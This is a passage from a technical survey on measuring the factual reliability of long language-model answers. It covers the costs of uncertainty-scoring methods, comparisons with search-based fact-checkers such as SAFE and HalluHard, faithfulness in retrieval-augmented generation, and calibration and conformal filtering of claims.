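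Bouchard and colleagues timed the comparisons on one Nvidia T4, a fairly old and modest graphics processor. With ten samples, comparing claims with whole answers took about 2.5 hours for a set of 400 or 500 prompts. At that speed, 125 comparisons take 9 to 11 seconds and 375 take about half a minute. Matching each claim to its closest counterpart in every sample would need 5 × 25 × 25 = 3,125 comparisons, or around four minutes. Scoring five sentences instead of 25 claims would need only 25 comparisons and no model call to split the answer, because ordinary software can find the sentences.

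### Why the number of calls can mislead

A call that writes a whole biography takes more computation than one that answers "seven". GPT-4o's biographies in the same study averaged 96 words, so five samples come to about 480 words. Gunjal and Durrett's atomic claims averaged 7.6 words, so a list of 25 adds about 190, for a total of 670. If a question takes ten words and an answer five, the question method generates about 1,200 words, including the list of claims. The graph method generates at least 1,600 because it lists the claims of six answers, though it makes less than a tenth as many calls. The question method processes more input, since each call that writes a question includes the full original answer.

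The number of calls affects the cost more if the model reasons before it answers. Suppose output costs $10 per million tokens (an invented price) and every call produces 500 tokens of hidden reasoning. Comparing claims with samples then costs about 4 cents per answer, including 3 cents for reasoning. The question method costs about 90 cents, nearly all of it for reasoning.

### Methods that use probabilities and internal states

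The product of token probabilities takes almost no extra computation, because the model has already computed the probabilities. CCP also has to run an entailment model on the alternatives to each word. Fadeeva and colleagues timed both methods on biographies written by Mistral 7b. Generating and scoring took 18.5 seconds with the product, 20.1 seconds with CCP and an entailment model of 350 million parameters, and 19.1 seconds with CCP and one of 22 million. CCP added 8% with the larger entailment model and 3% with the smaller one, although the 3% increase is within the margin of error.

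This increase is small even though CCP makes many comparisons. If each of 25 claims has four content words with nine alternatives each, CCP makes 900 comparisons, while resampling makes 125. But CCP compares fragments of a few words instead of whole answers, and the program can process many of them at once. The percentage increase should be smaller for a larger language model, because the entailment model stays the same size.

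Shelmanov and colleagues measured a wider set of methods on 800 texts, also by a Mistral 7B model:

| Method | Added time | Extra GPU memory |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum entropy | 0.2% | – |
| SAPLMA | 4.7% | 4 MB |
| UHead | 4.9% | 40 MB |
| Lookback ratios | 5.5% | under 1 MB |
| Factoscope | 6.1% | 32 MB |
| CCP | 8.6% | 1,546 MB |

SAPLMA's small network adds almost as much time as UHead's transformer, so most of that time probably goes into collecting the language model's internal values. A service that uses UHead may also have to give up fast attention software such as FlashAttention.

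A linear probe is simpler still, because it uses hidden states the model has already computed. Obeso and colleagues call the added computation negligible but give no timing. Attaching the probe to a second model takes more computation, because that model has to read the whole answer. Reading an answer is still much faster than generating one, since a model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once.

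### Asking the model, and searching for evidence

P(True) takes one call per claim, so the example needs 26 calls, including the one that splits the answer into claims. Each P(True) reply needs only one token. A single prompt can instead ask for confidence numbers for all 25 claims, which reduces the total to two calls. The model then writes later ratings with the earlier ones in its context, which could influence the later ratings. Confidence numbers written into the answer itself need no extra call and add only a few tokens each.

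Checking claims against sources costs far more. SAFE, a fact-checker that searches Google, makes five searches per claim, or 125 for this answer. If a language model writes each query and then gives one verdict, that takes six calls per claim, or 150 in all, plus the work of splitting the answer into claims. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* reports that SAFE costs $0.49 and takes 28 minutes per answer. At the invented price above, comparing claims with five samples would cost less than one cent for a model without hidden reasoning.

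### The missing cost of claim extraction

The timings for CCP and the trained detectors both leave out claim extraction. Shelmanov and colleagues argue that a small model trained for the task could do it with negligible computation, but they used GPT-4o. Even a small extractor may add a significant amount compared with an overhead of 5% or 8%. The list of 25 claims is about twice as long as the answer, so an extractor a tenth the size of the original model would add roughly 20% to the computation needed to generate the answer.

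Methods that score the original tokens also have to match each claim to its words in the answer. Fadeeva and colleagues' matching prompt handles one claim at a time, so this answer needs 25 more calls. Their OpenAI bill for four English models was $40, mainly for splitting and matching. That is about 10 cents for each of the 400 biographies, while each GPT-3.5-turbo biography cost 13 cents to generate.

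Bouchard and colleagues do count extraction, as the "+ 1" in each formula. CCP's 8% leaves out the splitting and matching calls, so a fair comparison with six extra generations includes them. Token-level probes don't need these calls if the reader only needs highlighted words, and Shelmanov and colleagues also released versions of UHead that score tokens directly. CURE has no separate extraction step either.

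### One-off costs

Shelmanov and colleagues spent about $100 on labels for one model's answers to 3,300 biography prompts. The answers contained about 58,000 claims, so labeling cost less than a fifth of a cent per claim. Language model calls for the whole project, which covered several models, more subjects and the test sets, cost about $4,000. Training one detector, including the search for good settings, took about 150 GPU hours.

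At an assumed price of $1 per GPU hour, labelling and training cost $250 for one detector. That works out to 0.025 cents per answer over a million answers, but 50 cents per answer over 500, which is about the price of checking an answer with SAFE. Trained detectors therefore suit services with many users, while someone with a few hundred answers to check would do better with resampling.

Labels based on web searches cost more than GPT-4o's unaided judgements. Obeso and colleagues describe their labelling as expensive but don't give a price. If it cost as much per answer as SAFE, labelling their roughly 22,000 long training answers would have cost about $11,000.

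A new language model needs a new probe, because its hidden states have a different meaning, but it may not need new labels. Developers can pass the old labelled answers through the new model and train a probe on the resulting hidden states. The transfer tests in the section on hidden states showed that this reduces accuracy only slightly. Developers who do collect new labels need not collect many. For three of their five models, Obeso and colleagues trained probes on only 2,000 of each model's own answers and reached an AUROC of 0.87 to 0.90 with adapters. They have published their labelled data, and Shelmanov and colleagues have published trained detectors for several Mistral, Llama and Gemma models.

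### Delay

Five samples cost five times as much as one, but they need not take longer, because they depend only on the prompt and a service can generate them at the same time as the answer. The remaining delay comes from extracting the claims and running the entailment comparisons. Extraction may well be the slower step, since a model that writes the claims at the same speed as the answer takes about twice as long to write them. Splitting the sentences into claims in parallel would shorten this.

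The question method requires the most calls, but they run in only three rounds. The model splits the answer, writes all the questions at once, and answers them all at once. A limit on simultaneous requests could still slow this down, and Bouchard and colleagues left generation times out of their results partly because such limits vary between services. The graph method requires fewer calls, but its five merges have to run in order because each one adds to the list from the previous merge.

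A token-level probe can flag a wrong name before the user has read the sentence, but CCP and the main version of UHead have to wait until the claims are available. SAFE would take less than its current 28 minutes if it checked claims in parallel, but it would still have to wait for the answer and then for the searches.

### Ways to spend less

The simplest way to reduce computation is to use fewer samples. For methods that compare claims with samples, going from ten samples to five cuts the work from 11 generations and 250 comparisons to 6 generations and 125 comparisons, with almost no loss of accuracy. Three samples would need 4 generations and 75 comparisons.

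Smaller entailment models save memory and some time, and CCP was no less accurate with them in Fadeeva and colleagues' tests. Bouchard and colleagues used only one entailment model, so their results do not show whether a small one could compare claims with whole biographies equally well.

A checker can also make fewer searches. BAFE, the checker developed for *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, makes one search per claim instead of the five that SAFE makes, and many of SAFE's extra searches return duplicates.

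Once trained, a semantic entropy probe can score an answer without any sampling. Kossen and colleagues introduced these probes in 2024, and Obeso and colleagues describe them as small classifiers that estimate semantic entropy from hidden states alone. To train one, developers sample several answers to each training question, compute the semantic entropy, and train the probe to predict it, so they need no true or false labels. The probe ranks answers somewhat less well than real sampling does and, like sampling, should also miss misconceptions that the model repeats. Kossen and colleagues worked with short answers, and biographies may be harder.

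The largest reduction in work may come from using a score that takes little compute to choose which claims to check more thoroughly. According to Fadeeva and colleagues, Varshney and colleagues (2023) use token probabilities to find the most uncertain parts of an answer and check only those against an outside source. Suppose 5 of the 25 claims are false, and a detector catches 72% of the false claims and flags 10% of the true ones, as Obeso and colleagues' adapter probe did for entities. The detector would flag 5.6 claims on average, so SAFE, at five searches per claim, would make 28 searches instead of 125. But SAFE would not check the 1.4 false claims per answer that the detector missed on average.

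### What each method requires

The generations below include extraction where a method needs it, and assume 25 claims, five samples and one matching call per claim.

| Method | Access needed | Extra generations | Delay after the answer | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of probabilities | Token probabilities | 26 | Extraction and matching | None |
| CCP | Probabilities of alternatives too | 26 | The same, plus short comparisons | None |
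| Linear probe on tokens | Hidden states | 0 | None | Labelled answers |
| UHead on claims | Attention weights and probabilities | 26 | Extraction and matching | Labelled claims |
| Semantic entropy probe, short answers | Hidden states | 0 | Almost none | Sampled answers, no truth labels |
| Number written in the answer | Text | 0 | None | None, but graded answers help |
| P(True), one claim at a time | Probability of "True" | 26 | Extraction and one short round | None |
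| Stated numbers, all claims together | Text | 2 | Extraction and one call | None |
| Agreement with whole samples | Text | 6 | Extraction and 125 comparisons | None |
| Graph | Text | 16 | Extraction, five merges in order, about 375 comparisons | None |
| Questions | Text | 176 | Extraction, two more rounds, 125 comparisons | None |
| SAFE | Text and a search engine | About 150, plus 125 searches | 28 minutes as published | None |

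## The model's own confidence compared with checking against sources

Searching for sources takes far more work than computing most confidence scores, but it can bring in facts the model never learned. However, the search can miss the right page, or the checker can misread it, so checking against sources isn't always more accurate than using the model's own confidence.

### How a search-based checker reaches a verdict

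*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes SAFE as the checker that most work on long answers still uses. A language model first splits the answer into claims that make sense on their own. For each claim, it writes a search query, reads the snippets that Google returns, and uses them to write the next query. For "Madonna has won 20 Grammy Awards", the first search might return a list of her albums, so the second query might ask for her total number of Grammys. After five rounds, the model decides whether the snippets support the claim.

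VeriScore, another search-based checker, extracts only claims that can be checked against a source, so it skips opinions and advice. It then uses each claim as the search query.

SAFE uses only the snippets, not the full pages. If the Grammy total is in a table further down the page, SAFE may reject a true claim. It may also accept a false one, for example if a snippet cuts off "20 Grammy nominations" after "Grammy".

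HalluHard's own checker opens the pages. In each round it can fetch up to two web pages and one PDF, and it stops searching once it judges the evidence sufficient. It then passes the most relevant passages, about 1,500 words in all, to a judging model. Two postgraduate students labelled about 120 claims from answers to research questions, and Fan and colleagues compared three checkers with the labels the students agreed on:

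| Comparison | The cited source exists | The source supports the claim |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's checker | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE | 94.0% | 81.8% |

Checking whether a source exists is easier than determining its contents. Reading full pages seems to help with determining contents, although the gap between SAFE and HalluHard's checker is only about seven claims.

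### What each approach misses

The two approaches fail in different situations:

| Situation | The model's own confidence | A check against sources |
|---|---|---|
| The model learned a wrong Grammy count from many texts | High for the wrong count | Finds the error if a reliable page gives the right count |
| Madonna wins another Grammy after the model's training | High for the old count | Finds the error if the page is up to date |
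| A true detail appears on no page the search finds | May be high | Usually rejects the claim |
| The search finds someone else with the same name | Unaffected | May accept a false claim or reject a true one |
| The source repeats the model's mistake | High for the mistake | Accepts the mistake |

Fadeeva and colleagues list the first two situations as limitations of their method. The last is the hardest to deal with because a widely copied error can appear in both the training text and the search results.

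A checker can also make mistakes when it has the right page. Fadeeva and colleagues suggest three reasons for FActScore's mistakes. The passage it retrieves may lack a detail found elsewhere in the article, the article may word the fact differently or spread it over several sentences, or the judging model may answer wrongly. FActScore rejected the claim that Ray Charles used elements of Latin music, although his Wikipedia article says that "What'd I Say" combined gospel, jazz, blues and Latin music. It accepted the claim that Van Gogh was a pastor, which the human annotators rejected. His article says he failed the entrance exam for a theology course.

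CCP made the same two mistakes, with a confidence of 0.28 for the claim about Ray Charles and 0.86 for the one about Van Gogh. With a threshold of 0.5, it agrees with FActScore on all ten examples in the paper, including five that FActScore got wrong. Ten examples are too few to show how often the two methods make the same mistakes, but combining them helps less when they do.

### CCP against FActScore on 100 claims

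The most direct comparison of the two approaches uses the 100 hand-labelled Vicuna 13b claims, on which CCP had an AUROC of 0.78 and FActScore 0.72. With about 70 true and 30 false claims, each figure has a standard error of about 0.05, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

AUROC also puts FActScore at a disadvantage here, because FActScore outputs only yes or no. CCP can gain AUROC by ranking claims within the group that FActScore accepts and within the group it rejects. For a yes-or-no checker, AUROC is the average of the share of true claims it accepts and the share of false claims it rejects. FActScore was right on 77.2% of the claims, which implies that it accepted about 85% of the true claims and rejected about 59% of the false ones.

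A fairer test would set CCP's threshold so that it also wrongly flags 15% of true claims, then count the false claims it catches. Fadeeva and colleagues do not report this number. If CCP's scores for true and false claims followed two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.78 would correspond to catching about 52% of false claims, slightly fewer than FActScore catches. Real CCP scores are unlikely to follow bell curves exactly, but the calculation shows that the higher AUROC does not necessarily mean CCP catches more errors.

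Using biographies of very famous people also affects the comparison, because a model's training text covers them well. For little-known people or events after training, the model's confidence would be based on less information. Wikipedia may have gaps there too, but the test could not penalize FActScore for them, because the annotators also used Wikipedia to decide what was true.

The result shows that a score computed without any sources can come close to an automatic checker from 2023 on familiar subjects. None of the studies described here compared CCP with a current checker that opens full pages on the same human labels, so we can't conclude from them that confidence can replace such a checker.

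### A study of claim scores for decisions

Abbasli, Toyoda and colleagues (2026), in *Claim-Level Confidence Calibration for Reliable Decision Making with Large Language Models*, propose to score each claim so that a user can accept it, look it up or pass it to a person. Their August 2026 study lists another language model, a retrieval system and a web search as possible ways to verify a claim. But it reports no separate results for the three, and the scores in its main experiments come from the models themselves:

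confidence = α × (share of samples that contain the claim) + (1 − α) × (the model's own score for the claim)

For GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the model's own score is the confidence it states, and for the smaller open models it is the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Where possible, α was tuned on a separate set of questions.

Abbasli and colleagues tested the method on TriviaQA, a set of ordinary trivia questions, and on TruthfulQA, a set written to provoke common misconceptions. The fourth column of the table gives the average error rate on TruthfulQA as the least confident answers are discarded one at a time. The last column is calculated from the AUROC, as explained below.

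| Model | AUROC, TriviaQA | AUROC, TruthfulQA | Average error rate, TruthfulQA | Error rate if one answer were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.549 | 0.181 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.619 | 0.278 | 0.003 | 0.003 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.621 | 0.151 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.623 | 0.370 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.618 | 0.333 | 0.001 | 0.003 |

An AUROC below 0.5 means that wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones. Abbasli and colleagues conclude that the models confidently repeat misconceptions, and that a system therefore needs cross-examination or outside evidence as well as the model's confidence.

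The error rates in the table undermine the evidence for that conclusion, plausible as it is, because they imply that nearly every answer counted as correct. The test half of TruthfulQA has about 408 questions. If only one answer were wrong, the average error rate would be roughly −log(AUROC)/408, and for four of the five models this gives exactly the published figure. An AUROC that depends on a single wrong answer is almost no evidence about misconceptions in general.

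The calibration results have the same problem. GPT-4o had a calibration error of 0.41 on TruthfulQA, which the study attributes to confident mistakes. But if nearly all its answers were correct, its average confidence must have been about 0.59, which is too low. The labels may also have been too lenient, since it would be surprising if a model with 8 billion parameters avoided almost every misconception in a set designed to provoke them. The study recommends retrieving evidence for claims with low confidence but does not test this.

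### What web search changes

HalluHard tests models that can search while they write, which is different from checking an answer afterwards. It has 950 opening questions about law, research papers, medical guidelines and programming. Another language model generates a follow-up question after each of the first two answers, so each conversation has three. The tested model must cite a source for every factual claim, except in the programming tasks.

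A claim counts as hallucinated if its source does not exist or does not support it, so a true claim with the wrong citation is an error. For programming, a whole answer counts as hallucinated if it installs, imports or calls something that does not exist. The table gives the percentage of hallucinated claims or answers from February 2026.

| Subject | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 with search | GPT-5.2 (thinking) | GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search |
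|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 44.8 | 33.0 | 33.5 | 35.6 |
| Research | 84.0 | 29.6 | 75.3 | 52.6 |
| Medicine | 85.6 | 29.2 | 74.0 | 48.8 |
| Programming | 25.7 | 29.0 | 32.2 | 15.8 |
| Average | 60.0 | 30.2 | 53.8 | 38.2 |

Search halved Opus 4.5's average rate, with most of the drop coming from research and medicine questions. The rate rose slightly for Opus 4.5 in programming and for GPT-5.2 in law, but both rises are so small that they could be due to chance. Both models now have successors, which may do better.

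For the research questions, Fan and colleagues also separate the two kinds of failure:

| Model | Source does not exist | Source does not support the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2 (thinking) with search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

Search removed about four fifths of the invented references for both models. It removed 65% of the unsupported claims for Opus but only 30% for GPT-5.2. One unsupported claim cited a real paper about SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, and said the questions cover time-sensitive knowledge. The paper stresses that the answers should not change over time. A reader who only checked that the paper exists would miss the mistake.

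Part of the remaining problem is that the models could not open PDFs from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. GPT-5.2 cited research papers more often, while Opus cited more encyclopaedia pages. This difference may partly explain Opus's lower rate, since encyclopaedia pages are easier for the models to read.

These rates are far higher than those on common subjects. Fan and colleagues cite a hallucination rate of about 1% for the GPT-5 family on LongFact without search, and 95% accuracy for GPT-5 on SimpleQA with search. HalluHard deliberately asks about niche material. In a separate test with short questions, models declined to answer more often when a painting or paper was invented than when it was real but obscure. Fan and colleagues suspect that a model has seen just enough about an obscure item to encourage a guess. A search may also find little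 about such items.

### Faithful to the document and true

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search finds documents first, and the model writes its answer from them. A claim is faithful if the documents support it. It can be faithful without being true, and true without being faithful. Suppose the search returns a fan page that wrongly credits Madonna with 20 Grammys and gives her correct birthplace:

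| Claim in the answer | Faithful to the page? | True? |
|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace is Bay City, Michigan. | Yes | Yes |
| She has won 20 Grammy Awards. | Yes | No |
| She has won seven Grammy Awards. | No | Yes |
| She has won an Emmy Award. | No | No |

Giving the model documents also changes what its own confidence measures. If the page contains the number "20", the model can copy it with a probability close to 1, and new samples from the same page will probably copy it too. The high confidence then mainly reflects the page's content. Resampling without the page would show what the model has learned.

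A score for truth has to take both cases into account. By the law of total probability,

P(true) = P(faithful) × P(true | faithful) + P(unfaithful) × P(true | unfaithful)

Suppose a claim has a 10% chance of being faithful, meaning that the page supports it, and 95% of faithful claims are true. If the model knows the subject well and the claim has a 90% chance of being true without the page's support, its overall chance of being true is 0.095 + 0.81, or about 0.91. If the chance without support is only 30%, the overall chance is about 0.37. A faithfulness score would be 0.1 in both cases. FRANQ, a 2025 method by Fadeeva and others, estimates truth differently for faithful and unfaithful claims.

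Other detectors measure only faithfulness. *Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) has an open model read the documents, the question and the finished answer. A linear probe takes the average of that model's hidden states over the answer and predicts whether any part of the answer lacks support in the documents. As in the earlier tests with a second model, the model that reads the answer can be different from the one that wrote it.

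Rathmayr and colleagues trained the probes on 15,090 answers in which people had marked unsupported passages. On 2,700 test answers, the probes reached an AUROC of 0.88 to 0.89, depending on which model read the answers. Asking the same models directly whether the answer contained anything unsupported gave 0.42 to 0.73, although the researchers tried only one prompt. As in Obeso and colleagues' tests, the models' hidden states contained information that their replies left out.

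Part of the probes' score comes from pooling answers from six models, all from 2023. The share of answers with unsupported content ranged from 9% for GPT-4 to 56% for Mistral 7B, so a probe could score higher by recognizing which model wrote an answer. Within a single model's answers, the best probe's AUROC averaged 0.86. Each score covers a whole answer, so a reader could not use it to find which claim lacks support. An answer that faithfully copied "20 Grammys" from the fan page should also pass.

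### Looking up only the doubtful claims

A system can use confidence to choose which claims to look up, as in Varshney and colleagues' method. Suppose it looks up every claim with a confidence below 0.7 and deletes those the sources do not support. The scores are invented, and the model has learned the wrong number of Grammys from many texts:

| Claim | True? | Confidence | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
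| Her birthplace is Bay City, Michigan. | Yes | 0.95 | Kept without a search |
| She has won 20 Grammy Awards. | No | 0.92 | Kept without a search |
| She has won a Golden Globe Award. | Yes | 0.80 | Kept without a search |
| She does philanthropic work. | Yes | 0.45 | Looked up and kept |
| She has won an Emmy Award. | No | 0.30 | Looked up and deleted |

The system saves three searches and catches the Emmy error, but it leaves the wrong Grammy count in the answer. A better search engine would not help, because the system never searches for that claim. Catching that error would require a threshold above 0.92, and the system would then look up every claim except the birthplace.

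Looking up fewer claims costs less, and it can also reduce the number of true claims that the checker rejects by mistake. Suppose an answer has 100 claims, of which 20 are false. The model has low confidence in 15 of the false claims and 15 of the true ones. The checker accepts 10% of the false claims it sees and rejects 10% of the true ones.

| Procedure | Searched claims | False claims left | True claims lost |
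|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Delete the doubtful claims | 0 | 5 | 15 |
| Look up the doubtful claims | 30 | 6.5 | 1.5 |
| Look up every claim | 100 | 2 | 8 |

Looking up the doubtful claims saves most of the true ones that would be lost by deleting them all. Looking up every claim removes more errors but also deletes 8 true claims. Which is better depends on whether a false claim or a missing true one does more harm. Selective lookup leaves 6.5 false claims, and even a perfect checker would miss 5 of them because the model is confident in them and they are never looked up.

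*Grounding Probes* includes a related experiment, but its second stage is another detector instead of a search. Rathmayr and colleagues first scored answers with LettuceDetect, a small model that marks unsupported passages. They then sent only the uncertain answers to the probe, whose score replaced the first one. Compared with LettuceDetect alone, this raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 but lowered F1 (which combines precision and recall at one threshold) by 0.03 to 0.04. The two detectors use different scales, so no single threshold worked well for the mixed scores. Averaging both scores for every answer worked better, raising AUROC by up to 0.06.

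A lookup system could have the same problem if it shows search verdicts and unchecked confidence scores on one scale. A reader would also need to know which claims the system looked up, since a score of 0.92 for the Grammy count reflects only what the model learned. Looking up a few confident claims at random would help estimate how many of them are false. In the example with 100 claims, 70 pass without a search and 5 of those are false, so 14 random lookups would include one false claim on average.

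## Turning scores into probabilities and decisions

A good ranking is enough to choose which claims to check first, but deciding whether to delete a claim with a score of 0.55 requires knowing how often claims with that score are true. Few raw scores give this frequency directly, but they can be converted into usable probabilities using a set of labelled claims.

### How far raw scores are from probabilities

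Bouchard and colleagues measured the calibration error of 14 claim-level scores for each of their ten combinations of model and question set. Only 3 of the 140 results were below 0.10. The table gives the range across the five models for some of the scores.

| Score | AUROC, biographies | Calibration error, biographies | Calibration error, science and geography |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment by whole samples | 0.72–0.79 | 0.10–0.15 | 0.14–0.17 |
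| Closeness | 0.73–0.80 | 0.09–0.21 | 0.12–0.21 |
| Stated confidence | 0.59–0.69 | 0.09–0.23 | 0.06–0.28 |
| PageRank | 0.69–0.77 | 0.63–0.78 | 0.67–0.73 |

PageRank's scores are all close to zero, so its error almost equals the share of true claims. For Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies, the error is 0.71 and the share of true claims is 0.72. For GPT-4o's, they are 0.78 and 0.79. However, PageRank ranks claims nearly as well as entailment does.

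### Platt scaling and isotonic regression

Post-hoc calibration leaves the language model and the scoring method alone and learns a map from raw scores to probabilities. Platt scaling uses the logistic function σ:

*p* = σ(*as* + *b*)

Here *s* is the raw score, and *a* and *b* are the two numbers that minimize the average log penalty on a set of labelled claims. Suppose that fitting gives *a* = 3 and *b* = −0.2. The entailment scores from the invented Madonna samples then change as follows:

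| Claim | True? | Raw score | After Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her birthplace is Bay City, Michigan. | Yes | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| She has won a Golden Globe Award. | Yes | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| She has won 20 Grammy Awards. | No | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| She has won an Emmy Award. | No | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| She does philanthropic work. | Yes | 0.20 | 0.60 |

The low scores rise because many true claims appear in only one sample out of five. The last three claims are still tied because the map uses only their scores.

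If *a* is positive, the map keeps the claims in the same order, with the same ties, so AUROC does not change. The same holds for any strictly increasing map.

Isotonic regression does not assume a logistic curve and requires only that the probabilities never fall as the score rises. Suppose five labelled claims have scores of 0.2 (false), 0.4 (true), 0.5 (false), 0.7 (true) and 0.9 (true). Counting true as 1, the labels run 0, 1, 0, 1, 1. The second and third are in the wrong order, so the method replaces both with their average, which gives 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 1. This creates a tie, which raises AUROC from 0.83 to 0.92 here but could lower it on new claims. Too little data can also make the probabilities too extreme. In this example, the method gives every score above 0.7 a probability of 1 on the evidence of only two true claims. Platt scaling fits only two numbers and needs fewer labels, but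 it will be wrong if the real relationship does not follow a logistic curve.

Abbasli and colleagues applied Platt scaling to the likelihoods of short trivia answers, fitting it on separate questions, with mixed results. For Mistral-7B, calibration error fell from 0.044 to 0.010 while AUROC stayed at 0.621, as the theory predicts. For GPT-4o, calibration error rose from 0.090 to 0.232. Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it should not increase the error that much on similar data. The fitting questions may have differed from the test questions, or the fit may have failed. For Llama-3.1-8B, AUROC moved from 0.532 to 0.495. Platt scaling could only have left it at 0.532 or, with a negative *a*, changed it to 0.468, so the reported Llama figures probably contain an error.

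### What the labelled claims have to match

The labelled claims should come from the same model and the same kind of prompt as the claims the system will score later, and they should be scored with the same method. Claims from one answer tend to be right or wrong together, so they should all go into either the fitting set or the test set.

Errors in the labels make the fitted probabilities wrong too. The judge in the earlier example accepts 73 of 80 true claims and 4 of 20 false ones, so in a group where 95% of claims are true, it would label about 88% true (0.95 × 73/80 + 0.05 × 4/20). A map fitted to that judge's labels should not go much above 0.91, even for claims that are certain to be true, because the judge accepts only about 91% of true claims.

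Bouchard and colleagues used Llama 4's answers to test whether a threshold chosen on one question set works on the other. They chose the threshold with the highest F1 and concluded that it transfers well for the same score. For entailment on biographies, F1 was 0.840 with the threshold chosen on biographies and 0.812 with the one chosen on the science and geography questions. But 69% of the biography claims were true, so the second threshold did no better than keeping every claim, which would give an F1 of 2 × 0.69/1.69, or about 0.82. Thresholds are also specific to a score. Applying the one chosen for closeness to entailment lowered F1 to 0.757.

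### Right on average and wrong for a group

Suppose that claims with a calibrated score of 0.8 are true 80% of the time overall, but 95% of the time when they are about famous singers and 65% when they are about obscure ones, with equal numbers of each. The score is then correct on average, but 0.15 too low for claims about famous singers and 0.15 too high for claims about obscure ones.

Liu and Wu (2024), in *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation*, looked for such gaps in biographies that Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B wrote of 8,541 people. They grouped the people by Wikidata attributes, such as sex, and by pairs of attributes, which gave 77 overlapping groups. They fitted each map on 80% of the people and tested it on the rest. Their error measure squares the gap between score and accuracy, so the table shows its square root, which is roughly the typical gap.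 Each claim's score is the share of Llama 2's sampled biographies that contain it.

| Map | All claims | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| Histogram binning | 0.09 | 0.28 |
| Histogram binning with groups | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| Platt scaling | 0.01 | 0.24 |
| Platt scaling with groups | 0.01 | 0.08 |

Histogram binning rounds the scores to a few levels and shifts each level to match the share of true claims there. Platt scaling works almost perfectly overall, but in one group its probabilities are off by about 0.24. Liu and Wu describe that group's error as 263 times the overall error, but this compares squared errors. Without squaring, the ratio is about 16. The worst of 77 groups will look bad partly by chance, especially if it is small, but chance cannot explain most of the gap because the group-aware version reduces the worst error to 0.08 on the same groups.

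That version adds a term to the Platt formula for each group a person belongs to:

*p* = σ(*as* + *b* + the sum of *c*ᵍ over the person's groups *g*)

The group-aware form of histogram binning instead finds the combination of group and score level that contributes most to the error, shifts the scores there, and repeats until there is no further gain on the calibration data.

The group terms can change AUROC on a pooled test set because they shift one person's claims relative to another's. Within a biography, every claim gets the same shift, so the ranking stays the same. Better group calibration therefore gives readers more accurate probabilities but doesn't help them decide which claim in a biography to check first.

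Low calibration error also does not make a score informative. After ordinary Platt scaling, Llama 2's stated confidence had an even lower calibration error than agreement across samples, but a worse Brier score (0.161 versus 0.152).

### A guarantee for the whole answer

Calibrated claims can still add up to an unreliable answer. If an answer has 25 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true and independent of the others, the chance that all are true is only 28%. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, address this by choosing how much to delete so that everything left is true with a set probability. Their method builds on conformal prediction, a statistical technique that works with any score, good or bad:

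1. Collect *n* answers and label every claim in them. These are the calibration answers.
2. For each answer, find the lowest cutoff at which all the remaining claims are true. This is the score of its highest-scoring false claim, if one keeps only claims that score above the cutoff. If nothing is false, the cutoff is 0.
3. Sort the *n* cutoffs from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the allowed error rate α and take the cutoff in position (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
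5. In each new answer, delete every claim that does not score above this cutoff, and have a language model write a text from the rest.

With 19 answers and an error rate of 10%, the method uses the 18th smallest cutoff, because 20 × 0.9 = 18. If the three highest cutoffs are 0.81, 0.86 and 0.92, the 18th smallest is 0.86, and the filter keeps claims that score above it. The 0.92 could come from the earlier Madonna example, in which the model gave the false Grammy count that confidence.

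A counting argument explains the choice of the 18th position. A new answer has its own unknown cutoff. If the new prompt and the 19 old ones were equally likely to arrive in any order, the new cutoff is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in the combined ranking. The probability that it falls at or below the 18th smallest old cutoff is therefore 18/20, and in that case every claim the filter keeps is true.

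Mohri and Hashimoto prove that the probability that no false claims remain in an answer is at least 1 − α and, if there are no ties, at most 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1). The proof requires the old and new prompts to be exchangeable, the formal name for the condition about order. Calibrating on famous people and then answering questions about obscure ones violates this condition, as does updating the model. The guarantee also assumes that the rewriting step neither adds nor removes claims.

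The 90% probability is an average over new prompts and sets of calibration answers, so the rate can be lower for a particular topic or set of 19 answers. If the prompts are independent draws, about one such set in twelve gives a cutoff that works less than 80% of the time. With 1,000 calibration answers, the actual rate would usually be within two percentage points of 90%.

### How much of the answer survives

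Deleting every claim satisfies the guarantee, because an empty answer contains no false claims. The amount of text kept depends on how well the score ranks claims, and a single false claim with a high score in a calibration answer can make that answer's cutoff very high.

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on GPT-4 with 50 prompts from each of three datasets, labelling the claims themselves after finding many errors in crowd workers' labels. They scored each claim by how many of five new samples contained it. Filtering raised the share of biographies with no false claims from about 25% to 30% to about 80%, but removed around half of the claims. On ordinary search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of fully correct answers from about 75% to about 90%.

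The biography of Canadian journalist Michael Valpy lost his date of birth and a statement that he had been nominated three times for a literary award, but it still read well. The biography of Zamfir Ralli-Arbore kept only his years of birth and death, his nationality and his work as a political activist from Bessarabia.

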